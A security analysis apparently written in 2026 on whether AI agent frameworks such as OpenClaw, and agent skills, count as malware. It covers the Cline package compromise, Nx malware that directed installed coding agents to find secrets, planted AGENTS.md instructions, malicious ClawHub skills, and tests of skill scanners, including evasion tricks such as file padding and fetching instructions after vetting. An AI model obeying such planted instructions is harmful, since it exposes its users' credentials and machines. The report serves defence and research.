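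Khan reported the problem on January 1 and tried several times to reach Cline. He published his findings on February 9, and Cline's developers fixed the weakness within 30 minutes, according to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026). The next day, an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to have working Cline credentials. Khan told Cline, which replied on February 11 that it had revoked all its earlier tokens, but it had deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. Cline admitted the mistake to Khan after the February 17 attack.

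This is the most likely route, but the evidence is circumstantial. Between January 31 and February 3, Cline's nightly releases failed in an unusual way that matched the traces of a tool Khan had released to demonstrate such tampering. The Hacker News reported the theft by this route as fact, while SafeDep noted that nobody had publicly confirmed the method. Neither account identifies the attacker.

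### What OpenClaw can reach once it is running

The programmer Peter Steinberger created OpenClaw, formerly called Clawdbot and Moltbot. Two days before the attack, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) reported that he was joining OpenAI. By then OpenClaw was one of the best-known agent frameworks, with more than 160,000 stars on GitHub.

A user can send OpenClaw a request through a chat app such as WhatsApp. OpenClaw passes the request to a language model, then carries out the model's instructions on the computer. A component called the Gateway receives the messages. It runs in the background and can restart automatically whenever the computer does.

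Likhith describes OpenClaw as having full access to the disk and the command line. Its settings folder can contain API keys, the passwords that programs use for online services. OpenClaw can also read any other keys and passwords that the user's account can read, and on a programmer's computer these may give access to company servers and source code. An assistant needs much of this access to be useful, so the access is weak evidence of anyone's intentions. But it lets anyone who can give OpenClaw instructions do almost anything its owner can.

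### Conflicting verdicts

Likhith called OpenClaw an "exceptionally high-value implant", meaning software that an intruder leaves on a computer to keep control of it. Plate thought the attack had "more the character of a prank". SafeDep thought it looked like a proof of concept, meant to show that an attack was possible rather than to do damage. Snyk rated the actual impact as minor but the potential impact as very serious.

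| Source | Verdict on the release | View of OpenClaw | Advice on changing passwords and keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSV, malicious-package record | "Malicious code in cline"; code for embedded malicious code | Legitimate, not malicious | None |
| OSV, copy of Cline's advisory | Unauthorized release; low severity | Legitimate, not malicious | None |
| Plate | Low impact, closer to a prank | Benign | Not needed |
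| Likhith | Supply chain attack with a malicious script | High-value implant | None |
| Snyk | Low severity, high potential damage | Not inherently malicious, but useful to an intruder | Change any that were accessible |
| SafeDep | Apparently a proof of concept | Legitimate | None |

The two OSV records contain the same text, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. Cline's developers wrote the description that calls OpenClaw legitimate, and their advisory had no software-weakness code. The malicious-package record combines that description with reports from Google and Amazon, which entered the collection in March. Amazon's report says only that the package contained malicious code. The copy of Cline's advisory arrived in September from GitHub's malware feed, which suggests GitHub had also come to classify the release as malware.

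The heading and the description therefore came from groups with different purposes. OpenSSF's collection warns people about packages they should not install, and the word "malicious" does that quickly. Cline's developers had to tell worried users what was now on their computers, and they also had an interest in describing their own security failure mildly.

The weakness code fits less well than the heading. It stands for code that "appears to be malicious in nature", but the added command is identical to the one OpenClaw gave new users in its installation instructions. A scanner that labeled the command itself as malicious would also flag everyone who followed those instructions, even though they had chosen to run it and people who installed the Cline package had not.

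Snyk warned about a different situation from the one on February 17. It quoted the researcher Yuval Zacharia, who argued that an attacker who could send instructions to an installed agent would need no malware of their own: "The agent is the implant, and plain text is the protocol." This describes well what an agent could do for an intruder, but it applies here only if the attacker could send instructions to OpenClaw.

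### What the command left behind

Likhith and Plate disagree about whether the compromised version of Cline left OpenClaw running. Likhith wrote that OpenClaw "installs itself as a system daemon", a background program, and would therefore keep running after a restart and even after the user removed Cline. Plate wrote that the compromised version did not install or start the Gateway.

OpenClaw's documentation from early February supports Plate. It lists the npm command and the setup of the background service as separate steps, and the service has its own setup command, `openclaw onboard --install-daemon`. OpenClaw's *Install overview* likewise presents automatic startup as an optional step after installation. The Cline package ran only the npm command. Likhith was right that OpenClaw would remain on the computer after the user updated Cline, but this evidence suggests that it would not have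 been running.

Likhith also cited a serious flaw in OpenClaw, CVE-2026-25253, which he said let an attacker take full control by leaving out one field when connecting. Official descriptions differ from his. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026), OpenClaw accepted a Gateway address from a web link and automatically sent its access token there. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) adds that the user had to click a malicious link or visit a malicious site. The attacker could then use the stolen token to control the user's Gateway.

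The flaw affected only versions before 2026.1.29, as Likhith noted. According to Openclaw Newsletter, the npm package had reached version 2026.2.15 by the day before the attack. The Cline package requested the latest version, so people who received OpenClaw this way did not get the flaw. Even an old version would have had no token to steal until someone set it up. If a developer already had a vulnerable copy installed through npm, the attack may have replaced it with a safer one.

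To control a computer through the new copy of OpenClaw, the attacker would still have needed to do three things:

1. Start the Gateway.
2. Connect OpenClaw to a language model, normally with an API key.
3. Find a way to send it instructions. The Gateway's usual address, as Likhith gives it, accepts connections only from the same computer, so this would have meant linking a chat account or changing the settings.

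The attacker's script took none of these steps, though none would have been difficult during the installation, when it could run any command that the user could. A commenter on LWN's item pointed out that OpenClaw is useless without a model, and that supplying an API key might have helped investigators identify the attacker. But the attacker might not have needed to supply one, because many people who install a coding agent already have such keys on their computers. Snyk recounts that in August 2025, attackers who had compromised the npm package Nx used the coding agents already on victims' machines to search for information to steal.

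Another npm package took more of these steps. OSV's *MAL-2026-4441* describes an install script that changed OpenClaw's settings so that other computers on the local network could reach the Gateway. The script also switched off a check on which devices could connect, set a fixed access token, and allowed web pages controlled by the package's publisher to send commands. OSV calls this a backdoor. Although OpenClaw is the same legitimate program in both cases, the label is justified because the configuration was malicious, as it was with the disguised copies of ScreenConnect.

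Plate's assessment of the damage therefore fits the evidence better than Likhith's, and Plate's advice not to change passwords and keys seems reasonable if nobody had started OpenClaw on the computer. Snyk's more cautious advice would make sense for a company that couldn't establish this or wanted to be safe while still investigating. Likhith's description was much more alarming, but he told affected users only to update Cline, check the version and remove OpenClaw.

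The attacker's purpose is harder to judge. Installing OpenClaw could have been preparation for a later release that would configure it. No such release appeared in the roughly eight hours that the token worked, but the attacker may have been planning to wait. Readers of LWN suggested that someone wanted to inflate OpenClaw's installation figures, to create a story about one AI agent installing another, or just to be funny. A prank or a demonstration seems most likely, since the attacker could have used the same token and script to install an ordinary remote access trojan or a password stealer on the same computers.

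### The OpenSSF definition applied to Cline

OpenSSF's definition does not depend on the attacker's purpose, so the package can be classified without establishing what that purpose was. The package meets the first condition because it was publicly available in a registry.

The second condition is the hardest to apply. Because the release didn't steal an identifier, it has to meet OpenSSF's other test, a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability that calls for incident response. There is no sign that data left anyone's computer or that anything stopped working, so the remaining question is integrity, which in security means that nobody has changed a system without permission. The release caused a modest loss of integrity because it installed a program with broad powers for every npm user on the computer without the owner's consent.

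The release also led to incident response. Users had to check which version they had, look for OpenClaw and decide whether it belonged there. A company that found the release on its computers would have had to do this before it could know that the damage was small. The uninstall instructions and Snyk's advice about credentials are also forms of incident response.

Someone could object that having to run a single uninstall command is too trivial to count as harm. OpenSSF's position on protest software gives this some support, since it treats a package that prints a political message as annoying but not malicious, as long as the package doesn't affect the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A prank that only printed "install OpenClaw" would presumably be acceptable for the same reason, at least if the package's owner had published it.

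But the owner had not published this release, and OpenSSF's reasoning about dependency confusion suggests that this matters a great deal. OpenSSF counts even empty dependency-confusion packages as malicious because it compares them to an account takeover, in which an attacker replaces a package's code. The Cline release resulted from an actual takeover of publishing rights and installed an agent, so by that reasoning it should count as malicious too.

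The third condition requires a violation of the registry's terms or a reasonable case for removal. npm's terms don't ban software like OpenClaw, so a verdict based on the payload alone would be doubtful. The case for removal is much easier to make, since whoever published the release had no right to do so. Deprecating the release was a mild response that left its files available, but their availability doesn't weaken the case for removal.

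cline@2.3.0 meets the definition, mainly because it changed people's computers without authorization. OpenClaw's own package is in the same registry but does not meet it, because a person who installs it on purpose has nothing to investigate or repair. OSV's heading and its description of OpenClaw can therefore both be correct.

The classification would be less clear if Cline's developers had added the command themselves. With a prominent notice and a way to decline, OpenClaw would have been an ordinary bundled program. Without notice, the package would have fit Microsoft's description of unwanted software. Whether it also counted as malicious under OpenSSF's definition would depend on how much incident response an unwanted agent requires.

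### The signals that exposed the release

StepSecurity's monitoring system flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. According to Likhith, it did so because the release came from a user account called clinebotorg, had no provenance attestation, and included a new install script. Earlier versions had come from GitHub Actions, the automated build service that Cline used for trusted publishing.

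Endor Labs relied on much the same differences. Its system compares each new version's code and publishing information with the previous version's, and Plate says this comparison exposed the release. SafeDep's tool used a language model to examine the changed file. It flagged the install script because the script ran a command that would install a program for the whole computer without the user's consent, and that program wasn't listed among Cline's dependencies.

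The grounds for suspicion would have been the same if the script had installed a text editor, so none of these systems had to assess whether OpenClaw was dangerous.

The change of publisher may have been a weaker signal than Likhith suggests. He writes that all earlier legitimate releases had used trusted publishing. But Khan had found a token in the nightly publishing process, and Cline told him on February 11 that "authorized Cline org accounts" had published all 41 versions it had audited. Plate's example of a properly published version is a nightly release whose name appears to contain a timestamp from about 50 minutes after the attack. StepSecurity raised its alert before that nightly release existed, so it must have seen attestations on at least some earlier releases. Still, Cline may have switched to trusted publishing only recently, in which case a change of publisher would mean less.

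Legitimate releases can also show these signals. On January 29, less than three weeks before the attack, StepSecurity (2026) flagged a new version of @kilocode/cli, a package from another project, because it had lost its attestation and gained an install script, two of the three signals in the Cline case. The release was valid. Its developers had moved their publishing process to a new repository and had not carried the attestations over. These two signals justify holding a version back while someone asks its developers about it, but they don't prove that it is malicious.

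An attacker with better access than an old token provides can also avoid the signals. In May 2026, a group called TeamPCP released malicious versions of several popular @tanstack packages through the project's own publishing process. Kurmi (2026), also of StepSecurity, reported that these versions had valid attestations.

Cline's developers could have prevented the release by following npm's recommendation to restrict token publishing once trusted publishing works. Plate suggests that users check new versions for missing attestations, but considers this practical only for packages they install directly. For the hundreds or thousands of packages a project may depend on indirectly, he wants package managers to be able to refuse any version that lacks the attestation earlier versions had.

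Waiting to install the new version would also have worked. StepSecurity's own product rejects versions less than two days old by default, and this one lasted eight hours. npm version 12, released five months later, requires approval for install scripts, which would probably have helped too. Cline's previous version had no install script, so its users would have had no reason to approve one.

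## Instructions and add-ons that make an agent harmful

The copy of OpenClaw that came with Cline could do nothing until somebody connected it to a language model and gave it instructions. Neither step would have changed OpenClaw's program files, so a scanner that examined only those files would have reached the same verdict before and after. An agent's behavior depends mostly on other things:

- the model, which often runs on another company's servers, where its provider can change it without touching the user's computer
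- plain-text instructions, which may come from the user, a file or a web page
- skills, which are add-ons for an agent, usually written instructions with optional scripts
- the accounts, passwords and files that the agent can reach

The damage a bad instruction can do depends on what the agent can access. For example, an instruction to send out every saved password does little harm on a computer with no saved passwords.

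### Attacks on agents that people already had

On August 26, 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software, on npm. According to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the Nx developers' own account, the attackers had stolen the project's publishing token by exploiting a flaw in its automated build process. The malicious versions were available for four hours by his account and just over five by StepSecurity's. They searched computers for keys, passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and posted what they found to public GitHub repositories under the victims' accounts. The data stayed public for hours or even days, according to Deepwatch's *NX Breach*.

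Unlike the Cline attacker, who delivered an agent without instructions, the Nx attackers delivered instructions for agents that victims already had. Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware in the Nx Malicious Package* explains that the malware looked for AI coding tools on the computer, including Claude and Gemini, and told them to list sensitive files. StepSecurity called this the first documented case of malware using such tools for reconnaissance and theft, while Snyk called it one of the first.

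The Nx packages were easy to classify because they stole data. The coding tools were legitimate programs that their owners had chosen, so labeling them malware would have been wrong. Deepwatch reports that the models refused some requests because of their safety training. The attack's success therefore depended partly on which model handled the request, and scanning the tools' files could not have revealed this.

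Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published in October 2026, describes an attack in which a coding agent followed instructions in a text file and tried to install a known malicious npm package on a customer's computer. The company's product blocked the installation. The file, named AGENTS.md, was in the Downloads folder and looked like ordinary engineering notes. Programmers use files with this name to tell an agent how to work on a project, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex follows the one in the folder where it starts.

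Forever Security found one such file on one machine, and nobody knew how it got there. This is thin evidence for the claim in the post's full title that attackers are planting these files from the web. The company's researchers then showed that a website could have saved the file without the user's approval, and that both Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code would carry out a planted file's instructions. The post also reports that about half of the company's customers run a coding agent inside the Downloads folder, but its summary for managers says only that half of the companies had employees using these assistants at all.

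The danger is still plausible, because operating systems ask for approval before they run a program from the internet but have no reason to do so for a text file. Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because agents are supposed to follow these files. That seems too strong, since an agent could at least ask before obeying a file in a folder that websites can write to. An antivirus vendor has fewer options, because it can't block every AGENTS.md without disabling a normal feature. In this case the defense worked because the package was already known to be malicious. With an unknown package, the product would have had to determine whether the instruction itself was malicious.

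### What a skill contains

People install skills on purpose, usually from a public marketplace such as OpenClaw's ClawHub. A skill is a folder with a SKILL.md file that contains a name, a description and instructions. When a user's request matches the description, the agent loads the instructions and follows them with its own permissions.

For *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 different skills from three marketplaces and GitHub. They found scripts in 44.1% of the skills on ClawHub, but in only 11.8% to 15.7% of those from the other sources. Most skills therefore contain no script for a scanner to examine.

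An attacker can put the harmful part of a skill in a script or in the written instructions. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill that summarizes data files, whose last step tells the agent to upload the file to an outside address for "validation". *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) points out that a malicious package usually runs when someone installs or loads it, whereas a malicious skill acts while the agent is doing something the user asked for, so reading a password can look like part of logging in.

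### How many skills are malicious

VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reported on February 2 that hundreds of the roughly 3,000 OpenClaw skills it had analyzed showed malicious characteristics. VirusTotal used a Google language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to read each skill and its scripts and summarize what they would do. Some of the flagged skills were insecure because of carelessness, but others were deliberate attacks, including all 314 skills VirusTotal had analyzed from one ClawHub user.

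One of that user's skills was called "Yahoo Finance", and no antivirus engine flagged it. It contained almost no code, but its instructions required people to download and run another program before using the skill. Several engines recognized the Windows version of that program as malware, and the Mac version was a known password stealer. VirusTotal concluded that the workflow itself was the malware.

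Bitdefender's *Technical Advisory*, from the same month, counted almost 900 malicious skills, nearly 20% of the packages on ClawHub. That count is a poor measure of the number of attackers. Guo and colleagues found that two accounts had published 81% of the 703 malicious skills they collected from ClawHub. Of the 703 skills, 86.3% listed a fake prerequisite, much as "Yahoo Finance" did. Yang and colleagues removed duplicates from the same collection and were left with 193 skills.

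ESET (2026) covered far more skills. Between March and May, the number of different skills it had scanned rose from 60,000 to almost 900,000. The number it considered suspicious rose from around 10,000 to over 25,000, and the number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000. Because the total grew much faster, the suspicious share fell from about 17% to under 3%, and the blocked share fell from 1% to about 0.3%. The larger counts may mostly reflect ESET's wider search.

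ESET does not formally define "suspicious". It separates skills that appear benign from "those requiring deeper analysis", then tags their files by what they can do. Among the skills it examined further, 84% ran commands without the user starting them, 31% downloaded other tools, 31% used some form of concealment and 6% loaded saved credentials. ESET acknowledges that many of these behaviors are not malicious in themselves and says the risk depends on their combination and purpose. Its "suspicious" class is therefore closer to a riskware category than to a list of probable attacks.

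Some of the skills in ESET's malicious group are debatable too. One loaded the user's API key for Gemini, which it needed to evaluate videos. ESET said it was concerned that the skill's authors could later change the instructions and take the key. Other skills in the group ran attacks with tools such as Mimikatz, which extracts passwords from Windows. ESET says these skills went beyond the administrative or educational use that their authors claimed. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) puts offensive skills in a separate class because context determines whether they are malicious. It reports 82 other skills that hid a malicious payload behind apparently legitimate functions.

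### Five skills that ClawHub did not block

After the February reports, ClawHub began screening skills with VirusTotal and its own scanner, ClawScan. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the marketplace from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that were still available. Of these, one had a "Pass", another had no verdict yet, and a third had a clean result from VirusTotal.

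Two of the five posed as assistants for traders and led Mac users to data-stealing malware. They used the same fake prerequisite that had already appeared in hundreds of skills, but with a new server. A third, omnicogg, had 22 MB of meaningless characters after its malicious command, because many scanners skip very large files. Another security company, JFrog, had exposed omnicogg in March, but people could still download it in mid-May.

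The other two did not need to infect anyone's computer. One, money-radar, offered advice about banks and brokerages but told the agent to use links that earned its publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommended products by editing a file on its own server. The other, letssendit, had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet before a new token launched, and the operator could buy that token first, at the lowest price.

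OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 doesn't give the number of skills it examined, so its findings can't be used to estimate how often ClawHub's checks failed, but the failures it found were varied. The trading assistants should have been easy to catch, while money-radar resembles the advertising software that vendors argued about in the 2000s. Whether money-radar was malicious or merely unwanted depends largely on what its publisher told users about the commissions, and a scanner built to find stolen passwords is little help in judging that.

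### What skill scanners examine

The simplest scanners look for fixed patterns, such as a command that downloads and runs a file, or a phrase that tells the agent to ignore earlier instructions. ClawHub has a rule-based engine of this kind. Rules are fast and predictable, but an attacker can evade them by rewording an instruction.

Many scanners therefore add a language model, which can compare a skill's stated purpose with what its text and scripts tell the agent to do. What the model is allowed to do varies by scanner. In Cisco's Skill Scanner, it can add warnings or make them more serious, but it can't remove a warning that came from a rule. In NVIDIA's SkillSpector, a second review by the model discards warnings it can't confirm. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard has an agent search the files, audit them and then review its own findings. ClawHub uses both SkillSpector and AI-Infra-Guard.

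Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. Skill-vetter, itself a skill that guides a coding agent through a review, performed best overall. With the model Qwen3.6, it missed 7.0% of the malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. With GPT-5.4, it missed 5.4% of the malicious skills but flagged 30.8% of the harmless ones. No marketplace in the study used skill-vetter. ClawHub's rule-based engine flagged none of the harmless skills but found only 7.4% of the malicious ones.

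These figures leave out the hardest cases. The researchers first rechecked marketplace skills that others had labeled malicious, and agreed with the label for only 95 of 157 in one collection and 148 of 193 in another. They then excluded skills with unclear intent and well-meant skills that could do harm, because the scanners have no separate category for either.

Even a scanner that matched the best result would raise mostly false alarms in a large marketplace. If a third of a percent of skills are malicious, as in ESET's latest figures, a scanner with skill-vetter's error rates would correctly flag about 310 of 100,000 skills and wrongly flag about 6,280. Only about one flagged skill in 21 would be malicious. Existing scanners flag many more skills. SkillSpector recommended against installing 45.8% of the ClawHub skills for which Yang and colleagues had its results.

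### The same scanner in different tests

Several groups have tested Cisco's Skill Scanner, with very different results. The scanner found almost nothing in *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), but in *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) it found most of the malicious skills and also flagged more than half of the harmless ones.

| Test | Setting | Malicious skills found | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
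| Yang and colleagues | Rules only | 36% | 12% |
| Yang and colleagues | With a language model | 88% to 95% | 17% to 18% |
| Guo and colleagues | Rules only | 36% | 10% |
| Guo and colleagues | With a language model | 93% | 37% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | Any alert counts | 91% | 55% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | With a language model | 85% | 67% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | Local behavioral analysis | 2.5% | 1.1% |

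The results differ partly because the two studies defined detection differently. Yang and colleagues required a warning rated high or critical, while *The Devil Wears Markdown* counted any alert when it tested the scanner without a model. The studies also used different models and test skills. An accuracy figure for a skill scanner is hard to interpret without these details.

SkillFortify, another scanner, shows how much a false-alarm rate can depend on the harmless skills used in the test. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026), by SkillFortify's developers, reports that it flagged none of 270 harmless skills. The developers had generated those skills, and the paper concedes that real ones, which routinely run programs and use the internet, would be a harder test. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, SkillFortify flagged 49.9% of the harmless skills and only 25.3%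 of the malicious ones.

The choice of malicious skills used in a test can reverse the ranking of scanners. Guo and colleagues found that VirusTotal detected 87.9% of the malicious skills they had collected from ClawHub, but only 21.6% of their full set, most of which they had generated to cover many kinds of attack. It flagged 4 of 4,000 harmless skills. VirusTotal would therefore defend well against a repeat of the early ClawHub campaigns but poorly against attackers who use other methods.

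Scanners that use a language model can also give different verdicts on the same skill from one run to the next. Yang and colleagues ran four of them three times with the same settings. On one set of marketplace skills, the verdict changed for 64.3% of the skills with AI-Infra-Guard, 57.4% with SkillSpector and 16.3% with Cisco's scanner. All four were more consistent on the other sets, but a developer or attacker whose skill fails could still reasonably submit it again in case the verdict changes.

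### Where judging text fails

Harmless skills often perform the same actions as malicious ones. Yang and colleagues reviewed 2,790 findings behind false alarms, and 36% concerned access to credentials, settings or other local data. One scanner blocked clawcall, a skill for making phone calls, because it sent an API key back to the service that had issued it. That is how logging in normally works. To distinguish this from theft, a scanner needs information about whose key it is and where it should be sent.

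Scanners also miss harmful skills. In scanners that used a model, most misses occurred after the scanner had detected the harmful part. Of skill-vetter's 177 misses, 151 were of this kind, and in 92 of those it treated the instructions as harmless because the skill's files contained no executable code. Antivirus software has long judged files this way, but the method fails here because the agent or the user carries out the instructions.

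Some instructions make the agent give bad advice without damaging the computer. AI-Infra-Guard detected one skill's instruction to bias company valuations but classed it as only a compliance issue. In Guo and colleagues' tests, AI-Infra-Guard and Cisco's scanner caught only about a third of the skills that put false or biased content into an agent's answers. Legitimate skills also tell an agent what role to play and how to respond, so a scanner has to determine whether those instructions serve the skill's stated purpose.

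Some harmful text never reaches the scanner. Cisco's scanner leaves out material that exceeds its size limits, which accounted for 39 of the 66 cases in which both its rules and its model missed the attack. A skill can fetch new instructions after it passes a check, as money-radar did, and ESET found one designed to rewrite itself. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 listed skills that pointed to abandoned GitHub repositories. A stranger could have registered those repository names, and the marketplaces would then have sent users whatever the stranger put there. A harmless-looking skill can also contain instructions to install a malicious one.

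### What defenders reply

Text causes problems for attackers too, because an agent may ignore an instruction, especially one that doesn't fit the rest of the task. Guo and colleagues ran their generated skills in an isolated environment to see whether each attack worked. Attacks through code worked 94.5% of the time, compared with 75.8% for attacks through instructions alone and 62.5% for hidden instructions.

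Scanners can also improve quickly. Yang and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's instructions to address the errors they had found. In one test with GPT-5.4, average false alarms among 150 harmless skills fell from 66 to 9, and the scanner also missed fewer attacks. But the benefit depended on the model. On a set of 154 malicious skills the researchers had not used before, the average number missed fell from 103 to about 65 with DeepSeek-V4 but rose slightly with Qwen3.6, from about 109 to 114.

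*SkillGate* (2026), which describes another scanner, argues that a warning matters less than a block. The scanner flagged 17 of 1,500 harmless skills and rated just 3 of them severe enough for a typical policy to block. It found only 76.9% of the malicious files, but that is a sensible compromise for a tool that interrupts people's work. Other groups have yet to repeat the test.

Holzbauer and colleagues recommend examining the project around a skill. They had a language model compare 2,887 skills, each flagged by two scanners, with their GitHub repositories. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. Two researchers separately checked 18 of the flagged repositories and judged all 18 benign. The analysis cost about a cent per skill. It left out ClawHub, the source of the best-known attacks, because skills there have no linked repository. The researchers also acknowledge that an attacker could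 write a convincing project around a malicious skill.

They also found little agreement among scanners. Of 27,111 skills that five scanners all examined, at least one scanner flagged 8,402, but all five flagged only 33. The researchers therefore want people to treat a result as an alert that needs context. A security team with time can investigate that context, but someone installing a skill at home may have nobody to ask. VirusTotal advises users to run agents in an isolated environment and keep them away from passwords and personal data, which limits the harm from an instruction that every scanner has missed.

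## Whether the existing tests fit agent frameworks

Skill scanners check what people add to an agent, but a security product also has to handle the agent itself. During 2026, most large vendors avoided labeling OpenClaw. They built tools that find it on a company's computers, and left the company to decide whether to keep it.

### What security products do about OpenClaw

CrowdStrike, which sells EDR software, responded early to OpenClaw with *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent*, published on February 4, 2026. It describes a dashboard of computers that look up the address openclaw.ai, an inventory of copies installed through npm, and an internet scan for copies that outsiders can reach. Customers can also run a package that stops the agent, uninstalls it and deletes its settings. CrowdStrike warns that intruders could take over an insecurely configured copy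 and use it as a "powerful AI backdoor agent", but it doesn't call OpenClaw malware or a PUA.

Among CrowdStrike, Sophos, Microsoft, Kaspersky and ESET, only Sophos appears to have a label for OpenClaw itself. McKerchar's *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security*, which Sophos published on February 13, mentions a new PUA detection named "OpenClaw AI Assistant". McKerchar, the company's chief information security officer, thinks people can run OpenClaw safely only in a disposable, isolated environment with no sensitive data. The label fits Sophos' idea of a PUA as a program that isn't malicious but may be unsuitable for a business. OpenClaw would fit Microsoft's seven PUA categories less well, since it doesn't show advertisements or try to evade security products. But Microsoft also describes PUAs more loosely, as a "grey area" that includes apps it doesn't "have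 a lot of confidence in", which would probably cover OpenClaw.

Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (February 19, 2026) warns that OpenClaw can take in untrusted text, download skills and act with whatever credentials it has, with limited built-in security controls. Microsoft's researchers advised against running it on ordinary workstations, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says OpenClaw is unsuited to run on standard personal or enterprise*.

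Even so, Microsoft chose to list OpenClaw and let customers block it. On May 1, Microsoft (2026) announced that companies in an early-access program could see which devices ran OpenClaw and block the common ways of running it. By June 2, Defender could find more than 20 kinds of agent. Microsoft's *Now generally available* (2026) put the number at more than 50 on October 29, including OpenClaw, Claude Code and the Cline extension. ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026), citing Dark Reading, put it at 60 in November. Defender lists these agents under "Assets", a heading that suggests things a company owns and wants to protect.

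Kaspersky and ESET both concentrate on agent frameworks' add-ons, called skills. *OpenClaw*, a mid-2026 article on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, gives the detection name HEUR:Trojan.ANSI.MalClaw.gen for harmful skills and reports that Kaspersky's products also watch for malicious activity by the OpenClaw framework. The article mentions no riskware label for the framework, although Kaspersky's riskware class already includes remote administration tools and web servers. ESET's *Is this AI skill safe to install?* describes a free checker that follows a skill's downloads and runs the skill in an isolated environment. ESET's *AI Skills Checker* has a middle verdict for skills with no definite malicious behavior but some warning signs, such as limited provenance or unclear permissions.

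The CrowdStrike and Sophos tools already existed when the Cline package installed OpenClaw on February 17. CrowdStrike's removal package looks for programs that npm installed for the whole computer, so a customer who ran it that week should have found the unwanted copy. The dashboard would probably have missed it, because a copy that nobody had started would not normally look up an internet address. But the removal package would also have deleted a copy that an employee had installed on purpose, along with its settings. Sophos' label likewise shows only that OpenClaw is present, so someone still has to know whether it belongs there.

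### Five tests and four cases

The table applies five tests (capability, the maker's intention, consent, configuration and current behavior) to a general-purpose agent such as OpenClaw in three situations, and to a framework such as ARTEX.

| | The user installed it | Another package installed it silently | It takes orders from an intruder | Its maker built it for attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Runs commands, reads files | The same, after setup | The same | Finds and exploits weaknesses |
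| Maker's intention | General assistant | The same | The same | Authorized testing, by the maker's account |
| Consent | The user's, but perhaps not the employer's | None | Perhaps to the agent, never to the intruder | That of the target's owner, if anyone asked |
| Configuration | The user's model, accounts and skills | Defaults, with no model connected | The intruder's token, chat account or server | A target and a scope |
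| Current behavior | Whatever the user asks | None yet | Whatever the intruder asks, or nothing yet | An attack, authorized or not |

In the first column, consent can be incomplete because an employee may install OpenClaw on a work computer against company policy. That copy is unwanted in much the same way as the text editor that a company had Defender block, though here the employer may object because of what the agent can access.

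The second column describes the Cline case. An analyst who looked only at OpenClaw's current behavior would have found nothing harmful, and its maker intended no harm. An analyst using NIST's older definition of malware would instead ask what the person who added the install command intended, and might reach a different verdict.

The user may have genuinely consented to the agent, because the third column includes copies that the user installed and an intruder later took over. The configuration can reveal the takeover, as in OSV's record of the npm package that opened OpenClaw's Gateway to other computers. A linked chat account is harder to judge, because the intruder's account looks like any other unless the analyst knows whose it is. The agent may also sit idle for a long time. In one of Huntress's ScreenConnect cases, the attacker waited five months before signing in.

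ARTEX usually runs on the attacker's own server, so the relevant consent in the last column is that of the organization under attack. A penetration tester can show a contract that names the target and the dates, but the activity looks the same with or without one.

Tests of capability and of the maker's intention give practically the same answer in the first three columns. Labeling OpenClaw as a PUA or riskware therefore doesn't distinguish a copy that assists a programmer from one that gives an intruder a foothold. Checking consent identifies the Cline copy, and checking configuration identifies the copy that obeys an intruder. For ARTEX, capability is enough to justify an alert, since a company has few authorized attacks that could be confused with real ones. DeepSeek Harness belongs in the first column, and its "Red Team Mode" plugin belongs in the last.

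### The "Remote AI Agent" sample

A program described in November 2026 is harder to classify. Rogue Authority's *Built for an AI at the controls* (2026) analyzes a small, unsigned Windows program that identifies itself as Remote AI Agent. The program fetches instructions from a server, which the post calls a relay, and carries them out one at a time. Its 11 functions include taking a screenshot, clicking a button, typing text and running any PowerShell script it receives.

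The post argues that the program was designed for an AI model to operate. Models that use a computer look at a screenshot, choose an action and look again, and the program works the same way. A person would find it very slow to use because it has no live view of the screen. But the program contains no reference to a model, and a fixed script could operate it equally well.

Some of its behavior is unusually open for an intruder's tool. It runs in a visible window that displays "REMOTE CONTROL ACTIVE" and instructions for stopping it. It also notifies the user, in Russian, that it will start again at every login. But one of its functions lists the computer's weak points. Some are covered by ordinary security advice, such as a short minimum password length, while others are known ways to turn an ordinary account into an administrator's.

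The most incriminating evidence is outside the program. Another address under the relay's domain leads to a server with a Russian-language control panel for guessing passwords to Remote Desktop, the Windows remote login service. The panel labels the working logins it collects "goods".

The capability test therefore classifies the program the same way as many remote support programs, and the author's intention is unknown. The visible window suggests consent only if somebody is sitting at the computer. An intruder who had guessed a Remote Desktop password could start the program in a session that nobody else was watching. Current behavior doesn't help classify the program, because the relay rejected the registration of the analysts' test copy and never sent it a job.

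That leaves the program's configuration, which is informative. The relay's address and a "fleet key" that every copy uses to identify itself are built into the program, so a company can't have its own account with this relay in the way that a help desk has one with ConnectWise. But the people behind the password guessing may instead be running the program on their own computers, to manage the machines that do the guessing. The fleet key, the default name "pc1" and the visible window would all suit that purpose.

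A security team that finds the program on a company computer should block it, since no employer would plausibly have chosen it. It is less clear whether the team should call it a backdoor. G DATA reserved that label for copies of ScreenConnect that intruders had plainly abused, and used "riskware" for copies where only the settings looked questionable. By that standard, "riskware" is the safer label until somebody finds the program on a victim's machine.

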